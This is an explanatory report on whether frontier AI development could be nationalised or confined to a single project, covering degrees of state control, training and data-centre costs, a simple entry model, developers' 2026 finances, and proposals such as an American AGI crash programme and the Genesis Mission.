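# Nationalised and Single-Project AI Development: Feasibility, Likely Leads and Governance

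## What a nationalised or single AI project would be

In nationalised AI development, a state owns or controls the organisations that build its most advanced AI, with or without their consent. In single-project development, only one organisation in a country, an alliance or the world is allowed to train such systems. The two ideas are often discussed together because the usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme on that model to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can do. For some time, the subject was discussed mostly among AI safety researchers and in classified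 policy meetings. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says it came to public attention in early 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over military use of Anthropic's models.

### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which set how strongly each small calculating unit in a network affects the units after it. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run or alter the model. Most leading companies keep their weights secret and sell access to their models over the internet, but developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights.

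The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers reach that point. They collect and clean data, then begin pre-training, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound while an algorithm corrects the weights after each mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and has traditionally been the most expensive stage. It produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet a good assistant. Developers turn it into one through post-training, in which they show the model examples of the behaviour they want or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Rewards can be based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. Post-training needs less computing than pre-training but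 a lot of human labour.

Running the finished model for users also takes chips, and "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, take more. According to the same report, progress since January 2025 has come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs, and less from making models bigger. So a monopoly on pre-training alone would cover less of what makes a model good than it would have a few years ago.

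Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, a count of single arithmetic operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) gives figures of about 2×10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and about 2×10²⁵ for its successor GPT-4, ten thousand times as many. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while a hundred thousand such chips running without pause would need just under twelve days. Effective compute adjusts the raw count for better algorithms, which get more out of the same arithmetic. If a new method reaches the old result with half the operations, a run of unchanged size counts double.

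Developers who don't need to lead can also get a good model more cheaply through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation works even when the stronger model's weights are secret, but it cannot by itself push the frontier forward because it needs a stronger model to copy.

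A nationalised or single AI project would need chips, electricity and people. The newsletter writer jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, compares the leading companies to heavy industry, with their land, buildings, grid capacity, gas turbines and computing power. A government can requisition these assets, but researchers are harder to secure because they can resign. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, accept this and would put the staff on civil-service pay and let anyone dissatisfied go elsewhere. The Cairo Review's article warns that a nationalised laboratory in China could lose its best people and fall behind, even with privileged access to the state's chips.

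### Who builds them now

In December 2026, private American companies lead AI development. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on 3 December, and that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind. Anthropic's main American rivals are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Chinese companies dominate open-weight development. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) names Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and gives Meta as the American example.

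Lambert also distinguishes open weights from open source, which includes the training data and code as well. This matters for any argument about monopoly because someone who downloads an open-weight model can post-train it but lacks the data and code to repeat the pre-training. They therefore depend on the original developer for the next base model.

### Degrees of state involvement

Neither the US nor the Chinese government owns the leading AI developers, but both already have a good deal of influence over them. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) use "nationalization" in the traditional sense of transferring private assets to state ownership, and coin "soft nationalization" for a gradual build-up of state control by other means. The degrees of control below run from loosest to tightest.

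1. Customer. The state buys or uses a model like any other client. Press reports in June 2026 had the US National Security Agency using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, as The Cairo Review relates.
2. Voluntary testing. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a 30-day channel through which developers can choose to give the government access to a model before its release.
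3. Binding regulation. Until January 2025, an order of President Biden's obliged American companies to tell the government about planned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and to disclose the results of safety tests.
4. Compelled contracts. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, lets the president make companies accept contracts that national defence requires; the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned in 2026 that he could use it on Anthropic.
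5. Part ownership. The US government already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and President Trump has said that it might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported in October.
6. Full ownership. In Switzerland a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code, an example that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives.
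7. Sole legal developer. No state has gone this far with AI. The nearest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Commission, founded in 1946, which took over all the plants, laboratories, equipment and staff of the wartime bomb programme, according to a summary on the news site OODA Loop.

This order is rough because ownership and control do not always go together. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give the US government five per cent of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A stake of that size would not ordinarily let the government decide when a product is released. In 2026, however, the government secured temporary restrictions on access to Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 over a reported way around the model's safeguards, although it owned no part of the company. China's government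 also steers developers it does not own, through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review concludes that this gives Beijing less reason to seize them.

A state can also skip a step and create very nearly a sole legal developer without nationalising anything. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act gives the president authority over the distribution of essential supplies as well as over contracts. If a president used it to send the scarce chips to one project, every other frontier training run in the country would stop for lack of hardware. Courts and Congress might not accept this reading of the Act, and Hastings-Woodhouse says that its feasibility is contested.

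Commentators disagree about how far up the list the United States is likely to go. Cheng and Katzke expect it to combine milder measures and treat a complete takeover as a last resort. They point to the size of the companies, several of which are worth more than a trillion dollars, the close ties between AI development and the rest of their business, and an American preference for private competition. A reader who replied to the essay thought they were treating AI as an ordinary technology, and that a government seriously frightened of superintelligence would get around the legal and economic obstacles. Both views could be right, since the obstacles are real at today's level of alarm and the disagreement is mostly about how alarmed the government will become.

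### Ownership, number and reach

Arguments about an "AI Manhattan Project" tend to answer three questions together: whether the state owns the project, whether there is only one, and whether it belongs to one country or several. Two papers from the research organisation Forethought treat these questions separately. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers only the number of projects, comparing one with several. *AGI and World Government* lists "government-led rather than private" and "multilateral rather than single-government" as separate desirable features.

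They are right to, since the answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others. The table gives an example of every combination. Examples with neither a named author nor an existing case are hypothetical.

| | One country | Several countries jointly |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned, one project | A US government project that absorbs all AGI development, the scenario in Hastings-Woodhouse | A coalition of democracies runs a joint public laboratory and closes its members' other projects |
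| State-owned, several projects | OpenAI and Anthropic as US government agencies, the proposal of Schneier and Sanders | Two alliances, each with a laboratory that its member governments own together |
| Privately owned, one project | One company that receives all the country's frontier chips by government order | One company with an exclusive licence from several allied governments |
| Privately owned, several projects | The United States in December 2026 | Competing joint ventures between companies from different countries |

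Mixed forms are also possible. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot and later absorb the remaining projects, eventually leaving a single project within the alliance.

"Only one" project can mean one in a country or one in the world. If the United States merged all its AI developers tomorrow, it would have a single project, but the world would still have at least two because the Chinese companies would carry on. The merger would end the race between American companies but not the race between countries. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a more ambitious version, which they call a US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to establish unilateral control over AI development everywhere. This is the only version in which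 a national project becomes a single project for the world, but they regard it as unacceptably dangerous.

### Three claims to test

Much of the case for expecting or wanting a nationalised or single AI project depends on three claims: that cost will force AI development to concentrate, that open post-training undoes that concentration, and that a single project needs special governance.

Belfield argues from cost. The computing used in training runs grew ten-thousandfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he thinks another ten-thousandfold increase is possible by 2030, to about 2×10²⁹ FLOP. That would take cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which he thinks only the richest companies and states could afford. As he acknowledges, this assumes that more computing will keep producing better models, that developers can bring enough electricity to one place, and that neither better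 algorithms nor training spread over many sites will make giant data centres unnecessary. Even if all of that holds, the argument shows only that there will be few developers. It doesn't show that they will be public or that there will be only one, since a few very rich companies could cover the cost as well as a government could.

Open post-training works against the concentration of AI development. Once one developer has paid for pre-training and published the weights, others can skip that expense and work on post-training, which is cheaper and has produced a growing share of recent progress. Distillation has part of the same effect when the weights are secret. Open weights are a strong answer to the worry that only a few organisations will have access to very capable AI. They do less to prevent a single organisation from being first to each new capability, because developers who distil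 or build on someone else's base model start from a model that already exists. A lead of a few months might matter little, or a great deal if AI is by then speeding up AI research.

The argument about governance starts from the possibility that centralising AI development makes things worse. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on the likelihood or desirability of a centralised American project to build AGI, which she defines as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. She argues that a careless or insecure project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does. Her proposals include rules for halting development in an emergency, protected channels for staff who dissent, and a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block the training of a new model. Barnett and Scher compare the dangers of a US National Project with those of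 today's lightly regulated private development. They judge that the national project carries less risk of misuse by outsiders but more risk of war and lasting authoritarian rule, and that the risk of losing control of the AI is high in both. Both authors favour an international halt, and their ratings are not based on measurements.

Private developers need rules too, so special rules for a single project need a further justification. The best one is that a monopoly removes checks that arise unplanned when there are several developers. At present, an unhappy researcher can move to a competitor, and a government that distrusts one company's safety claims can compare them with another's. When the state is the only developer, the body that would ordinarily regulate the project is also running it.

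## The cost of frontier training and how many developers it allows

Judging whether cost will concentrate AI development requires an estimate of that cost, and published figures differ about a thousandfold depending on what they include. One training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A leading developer spends several billion a year on research, and the data centres it relies on cost tens or hundreds of billions to build. These costs have grown at different speeds since 2023, and some are much greater barriers to new developers than others.

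### The price of one training run

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the cloud company Lambda suggested that training it cost over $4.6 million, according to Fortune (2024). Sam Altman put the cost of GPT-4, released in 2023, at "more than" $100 million. Later that year Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted models costing over $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion by 2025. The research group Epoch AI extended the trend to 2030 and projected a hardware cost of $140 billion, though Epoch's Jaime Sevilla calls this "a naive extrapolation" from past data (Fortune, 2024).

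Estimates for actual runs have stayed far below those forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million to train. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch's database at each date up to July 2026 and finds that the highest cost has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. The chart covers only models whose cost Epoch could estimate, so it may omit more expensive runs. Each estimate counts energy plus a share of the hardware. If a run occupies a set of chips for a tenth of their working life, the estimate includes a tenth of their price.

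Another way to estimate the cost of a run is to assume that the developer rents every chip. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the number of operations in the run by the number one chip performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent. A chip with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 30 per cent of that peak, performs roughly 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need about 94 million chip-hours. At $2 each, they would cost about $190 million. Denain and Wu allow for 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed in pre-training and for rents of $1.50 to $3.00. Across those ranges the same run could cost between $120 million and $560 million, so small differences between published estimates mean little.

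The growth rate is uncertain too. A tenfold rise since GPT-4 would mean that the cost has about doubled every year. In 2024 Epoch AI measured growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 3.5 times a year, which would have multiplied the cost by about 65 since GPT-4. The higher rate is at least consistent with Epoch's other figures, because training compute has grown fivefold a year while chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 per cent a year, and 5 divided by 1.49 is 3.4.

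Missing data probably explains part of the gap between ten and 65, since developers rarely publish what their models cost. Developers have also changed what they spend on. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's final training run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably more for developing GPT-5 as a whole. Epoch expected the next flagship model to return to a larger final run, so the decrease may have been temporary.

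### Research, staff and buildings

Before a final run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scale, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated the share of research computing spending that goes on this work, using earlier estimates for OpenAI and, for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the accounts both published before selling shares in Hong Kong. "Final runs" here includes both the pre-training and post-training of released models only.

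| Developer and period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A cost figure that covers only the final training run can understate the computing cost of developing a model by a factor of four to ten. The gap in the amount of computation performed is probably smaller than the gap in spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

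The split also affects how much a newcomer has to pay. A developer that can see what worked for the leaders should be able to skip many failed experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, as does Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Z.ai's share does not fit. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent if its Hailuo video models are left out of the final runs, but Denain and Wu say this figure is too low because they could not also remove Hailuo from the research total. They draw no firm conclusion from three companies, which seems right.

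Reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of the final training run. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI reported using ten times as much compute on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Denain and Wu assume that each chip does much less arithmetic during reinforcement learning than during pre-training, because the model spends most of the time generating answers to be graded. A FLOP count therefore understates the cost of this stage.

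Total research budgets are rising quickly. OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 training spending at $4.1 billion, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Salaries add to the cost of computing. Epoch estimated that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and energy for only 2 to 6 per cent.

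The broadest measure of a developer's computing bill also includes the cost of serving customers. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch's Josh You finds that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year.

Chips and buildings are another cost. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI during the year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts their investment at $156.1 billion in the first quarter, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before, and gives an expected total of over $1 trillion for 2027.

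A frontier developer can rent these data centres instead of owning them, so the cost of building them keeps a newcomer out only if nobody will rent it space. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which examines the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before a planned public share sale, the company's own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was $482 million. That is a little over one per cent of the price of a single such data centre. Anthropic rents nearly everything, even from competitors. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, leases capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

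### The case for concentration

Belfield's argument is strongest when it considers the data centre as well as the training run. The run he thinks possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. At $38 billion a gigawatt, the site would cost about $190 billion. The largest data centre Epoch knows of, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, less than a tenth of what the run would need. Belfield rules out academic groups, open-source groups and start-ups at that price, which leaves the richest companies and their partners, governments, or the joint project he prefers.

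Figures from 2026 add to his case. Models go out of date fast. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, finds that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A developer that skipped one generation to save money would soon lose most of its income, so it has to keep paying for research. The leaders' spending is also growing faster than the supply of data centres. If Anthropic's computing bill, now close to $40 billion a year, quadrupled twice more, it would reach about $640 billion, nearly as much as the large cloud companies are investing in 2026. The industry could not support several developers on that path for long, so either growth will slow for all of them or some will drop out.

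Forethought accepts that rising costs push towards fewer projects but doubts that they will leave only one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs, so a second has reason to enter. A single project might save society money by avoiding duplicate training, but markets don't always produce the cheapest arrangement. Competition may also produce enough extra innovation to repay the duplicated expense. Forethought also argues that American law is hostile to monopolies, but this argument is weaker than the others. Antitrust law can block a merger, but it can't make investors finance a second developer after the first has pulled ahead, and Congress could exempt a project that the government wanted.

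### A model of entry

The Cournot model, a textbook model of competition, makes the revenue argument more exact. Suppose that n identical firms sell the same AI service at a running cost of c per unit, and that the price p falls linearly as total output Q rises, so that p = a − bQ. Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the others produce. In equilibrium, each earns S/(n+1)² a year over its running costs, where S = (a−c)²/b measures the size of the market. A firm breaks even if this covers its fixed cost F, here a year's research and training. At most √(S/F) − 1 firms, rounded down, can therefore break even.

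S is larger than the revenue anyone would collect. A monopolist would earn S/4 above its running costs. The amounts below are illustrative, in billions of dollars a year.

| Market size S | Fixed cost F | Firms that break even | Each firm's earnings before F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 360 | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| 360 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| 3,240 | 90 | 5 | 90 |

When the fixed cost rises ninefold, the number of firms falls from five to one if the market stays the same size, but remains at five if the market also grows ninefold. Concentration therefore depends on whether the fixed cost grows faster than the market, and can't be predicted from a high cost alone. The row with two firms also shows that Forethought's rule slightly understates the profit needed to support both. A monopolist in that market would earn $90 billion, or 2.25 times the fixed cost. Two firms need a little more than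 double because they undercut each other, which leaves less total profit to share.

Because of the square root, the number of firms the market can support falls slowly when the fixed cost grows only modestly faster than the market. If there is room for five firms at the start, and the cost grows 3.5-fold a year while the market grows threefold, there is still room for three after five years. If the market stops growing but the cost continues to rise at that rate, there is room for two firms after one year and none after two. Once there is room for none, even a monopolist would lose money, so a state that wanted frontier AI would have to pay for it. The cost argument for state backing depends on this outcome, because room for one firm would be an argument for regulating a private monopoly instead.

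The model leaves out a lot. Firms selling identical services might cut prices more than it assumes, and the market would then support fewer of them. Firms with distinct products could coexist in larger numbers. The model also assumes that an early lead doesn't make anyone's research cheaper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing that the company is betting its business on AI that improves AI. If that works, the leader could extend its lead over equally well-funded competitors.

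The economic model's biggest omission is probably that developers choose F, their research spending. They spend more when they expect more revenue, because each wants the better AI model. In the economic model, a market of $3,240 billion would have room for 17 firms if research still cost $10 billion, but only five if every firm responded to the larger market by spending $90 billion. Market growth may therefore lead to bigger budgets without making room for more developers. Part of the rise in training costs is also a result of rising revenue, and would probably slow if revenue growth slowed.

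### The 2026 accounts

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times that of a year earlier. Tully reports an operating profit of $1.62 billion, excluding stock compensation and some other non-cash costs. The official accounts show a loss of $80 billion, nearly all of it from a change in the value of convertible notes. OpenAI was in a weaker position in 2025, with revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives these figures, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified.

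Anthropic also publishes the ratio of its revenue to its spending on computing. This was below 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025, about 1.4 in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.08 in the second. The first-quarter figure is an estimate, made by subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A ratio of two is not equivalent to Forethought's threshold, because the computing bill includes serving customers and leaves out salaries, and the revenue is what one company earns while competing with OpenAI, Google and others. A developer that covers its costs despite such competition is direct evidence that the market has room for more than one.

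The evidence on growth is more evenly balanced. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 per cent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. At that pace, it would grow 4.4-fold in a year, slightly faster than the company's computing bill has been growing and well above the 3.5-fold growth that Epoch gives for training costs. But the computing bill rose by more than 70 per cent in the same quarter, if Tully and You are measuring the same expense, and the ratio of revenue to computing costs fell to about 1.7. A few more quarters like that would support Belfield's argument. One quarter doesn't settle much, partly because developers rent capacity ahead of demand. Mowshowitz also blames the slower growth on Anthropic's models losing ground to OpenAI's, and customers switching between developers don't change the size of the market.

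Epoch counted five developers with frontier-scale computing at the end of 2025. The match with the model's first example is a coincidence, since some of the five depend on money from investors or profitable parent companies. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They stay in the market on far smaller research budgets, as the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai show, so following the frontier must cost much less than leading it.

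### Who can pay

Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains where most of the money came from. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company set up solely to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt. If Anthropic defaults, the lenders can sell the chips, and the chipmaker Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the loans. Another $15.2 billion is paying for five data centres, and Google guarantees part of the rent.

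Private lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the debt that Broadcom guarantees, but asked 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't, which is also repaid last. So investors will lend to a frontier developer on its own credit at a higher rate, and will lend much more when a rich supplier shares the risk. The partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028. At Epoch's price per gigawatt, fully equipped data centres on that scale would cost about $760 billion, several times the cost of the site that Belfield had in mind. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to limit computing growth in the near term.

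Shareholders have been as willing as lenders to fund frontier developers. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it in October. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own expansion. It also describes a winner-take-all market as unlikely because most large investors will hold shares in all the main AI companies. Belfield wrote that start-ups could not raise such sums unless they partnered with a technology giant. Anthropic fits this exception, since Google and Broadcom guarantee so much of its borrowing, but it also shows that an independent company can reach the frontier with such a partnership.

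Private money could still run short, most obviously if revenue stalled. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts in Anthropic's prospectus, and Mowshowitz puts the total nearer $800 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion of these commitments, which equals six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If sales flattened, the company would still owe that money, and the government might have to choose between rescuing it and letting it collapse. Schneier and Sanders propose nationalisation for this situation.

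The guarantors' finances could also weaken. Epoch projected in June that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they too would need reserves or outside money to keep expanding. Several developers depend on the same few suppliers and lenders, so a loss of confidence in one deal could stop the financing of many others. The entry model leaves out this danger because it treats each firm's ability to pay as independent.

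A project that sold nothing would need public money even in a healthy market. A secret military programme has no customers, and neither does a laboratory that must withhold its best model for safety reasons. Some versions of the American crash programme would be in this position, and their budgets would depend on how much money Congress approved rather than on S and F.

Other obstacles need a government's help but not its money. Epoch stresses that an AI data centre needs a large power connection, permits and equipment, which a developer can't simply buy along with the land. A state can speed up access to these for private companies, or ration them in favour of one company.

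Gaining control of a developer can also cost far less than its computing. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that two special shares will control Anthropic's board and most of its votes but carry no claim on the company's value. A government that seized only those shares might owe far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which the company hoped to sell shares, though Porcaro expects lawsuits and thinks engineers might leave. Investors would still have to decide whether to keep paying for the chips.

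## The proposal for an American crash programme

The idea of an American crash programme to build AGI became widely known in 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the near future of AI. In the chapter "The Project", he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expects Washington to move as quickly as it did over Covid, when Congress went from inattention to appropriating more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. Alarming demonstrations would come first, such as an AI that helps novices make biological weapons. Then the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power.

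Aschenbrenner doesn't think the government has to own the companies. He has in mind something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the state, the cloud companies and the AI developers. He expects the state to step in mainly because he thinks a private company probably can't stop Chinese intelligence from stealing its model weights. He also argues that the head of a company should not command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world, and that competition could push companies to race ahead when safety work needs more time.

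He is much vaguer about how the project would work and leaves the details "for another day". He doesn't explain what law would bring the companies together, what their shareholders would get or who could order a halt. He calls his main claim a forecast, but spends much of the chapter arguing that the project is the only sane option.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, made a similar formal proposal. Its top recommendation was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). That wording includes a goal and a historical model, but no budget or deadline, and nothing about what the government would do with AGI once it had it.

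### Epoch AI's estimate

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, tried to work out how large such a project could be. They assume that the government starts it, that it pools the private sector's chips, and that spending reaches the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon programme took at its peak. They conclude that by the end of 2027 it could carry out the run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, that Belfield thinks possible by 2030. That is 500 times the size of the run for xAI's Grok 3, the largest they knew of in July 2025. They aren't predicting that the project will happen, and they take political support for granted. The calculation goes like this:

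1. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of GDP in its peak year, which would be about $122 billion today. NASA took about 0.8 per cent at the height of Apollo, or $244 billion.
2. An Nvidia H100 chip delivers 2.2×10¹⁰ operations a second for each dollar. Berg and Ho assume that this improves by 30 per cent a year and that hardware takes 80 per cent of the budget. Three years at the Apollo rate then buys 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × $244 billion × 2.2×10¹⁰, or about 1.7×10²² operations a second.
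3. The run lasts 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. The chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed, and less precise arithmetic doubles that speed. The total is 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP.
4. As a second method, Berg and Ho count the chips that American companies were likely to buy anyway. They start from $99 billion of existing hardware and add about $230 billion a year, which gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They put a 100-day run on those chips at 3×10²⁹ FLOP. With the assumptions in step 3 it comes to about 1.9×10²⁹, close to their headline figure.
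5. They estimate that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7.

Private companies have already passed the spending in step 1. The table compares that spending with the investment figures from Axios and Epoch AI in the previous section. All shares are of the GDP implied by Berg and Ho's figures, about $30.5 trillion, so those for later years are slightly too high.

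| Spending | Billions of dollars a year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak, scaled to today | 122 | 0.4% |
| NASA at the height of Apollo, scaled to today | 244 | 0.8% |
| Largest cloud companies, first quarter of 2026 at an annual rate | 624 | 2.0% |
| Largest cloud companies, forecast for all of 2026 | nearly 700 | 2.3% |
| Largest cloud companies, forecast for 2027 | over 1,000 | 3.3% |

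The comparison is inexact because these companies also build abroad, and they use their data centres for ordinary cloud business and serving customers as well as for AI research. But if 17 per cent of the 2026 total goes to AI development in the United States, that spending matches the Manhattan Project's share, and at 35 per cent it matches Apollo's. It almost certainly reaches 17 per cent and very likely reaches 35.

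Companies have also probably bought more chips than Berg and Ho expected. If half of the $700 billion pays for hardware in the United States, that is $350 billion in one year, compared with the yearly average of $230 billion they expected. But the chips belong to competing companies and are spread across many sites. Even xAI's Colossus 2 has only an eighteenth of the capacity that the run needs. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, it could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a twentieth of the target. A 100-day run has to start in the third week of September to finish by the end of 2027, so a project that began now would have under ten months to gather and connect the rest of the chips.

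The power estimate of 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, so 27 million H100s would need about 34 gigawatts, or 38 with cooling and other overheads. Newer chips do more work per watt, which accounts for much of the difference. But Berg and Ho also assume 40 per cent utilisation and seem to have multiplied the power by it, although a chip doing 40 per cent of its peak arithmetic still draws most of its full power. Without that factor, the estimate would be as high as 18.5 gigawatts. Construction costs also suggest a higher figure. Three years of spending at the Apollo rate comes to $732 billion, which would pay for about 19 gigawatts at Epoch's price of $38 billion per gigawatt.

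Needing 18.5 gigawatts makes a single site much harder to power. Berg and Ho would supply it from 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants due in 2027, less than half of that amount, and use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first, as the Manhattan Project did with its priority rating. They also suggest expanding the site at Abilene in Texas, where they say 3.4 gigawatts are already planned. They estimate the extra demand at about 2 per cent of the state's generating capacity, but it would be nearly a tenth if the project needed 18.5 gigawatts. A determined government could do that, but the effect on Texas would be noticeable. Spreading the run over several sites would ease the problem, and Berg and Ho chose a single site because it is the hardest case.

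The total compute from the 100-day run also depends on how close the chips get to their peak speed. Denain and Wu allow for 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed in pre-training, which would reduce the total to between 0.7×10²⁹ and 1.6×10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho warn that such a large jump needs smaller trial runs first, which take time however many chips a project has. A project that puts every chip into one run also has none left for other experiments, or for the customers whose payments cover much of the cost of the chips.

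The spending that seemed extraordinary in 2024 is now normal, and the end of 2027 has become a very optimistic date. Even in July 2025 the estimate hardly depended on public money, since Berg and Ho expected private purchases to match the Apollo share if the trend continued. The government would mainly add the power to pool the chips, which they think would by itself bring progress in computing forward by about a year.

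### The Genesis Mission

The closest the government has come to such a programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the mission's purpose is to speed up the use of AI in science, and the order does not mention AGI. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that grew out of the bomb programme, must connect its supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories in one platform for researchers. The order provides no money, so the mission depends on what Congress appropriates.

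In July 2026 the administration put the federal commitment at more than $5 billion from over 15 agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the full list of problems the agencies are to work on, including the causes of chronic disease, childhood cancer, the electricity grid, new materials, quantum computers and 150 petabytes of data from space. Some are military, such as designing and testing parts for nuclear weapons faster. The list does not include building AGI or even a general-purpose frontier model.

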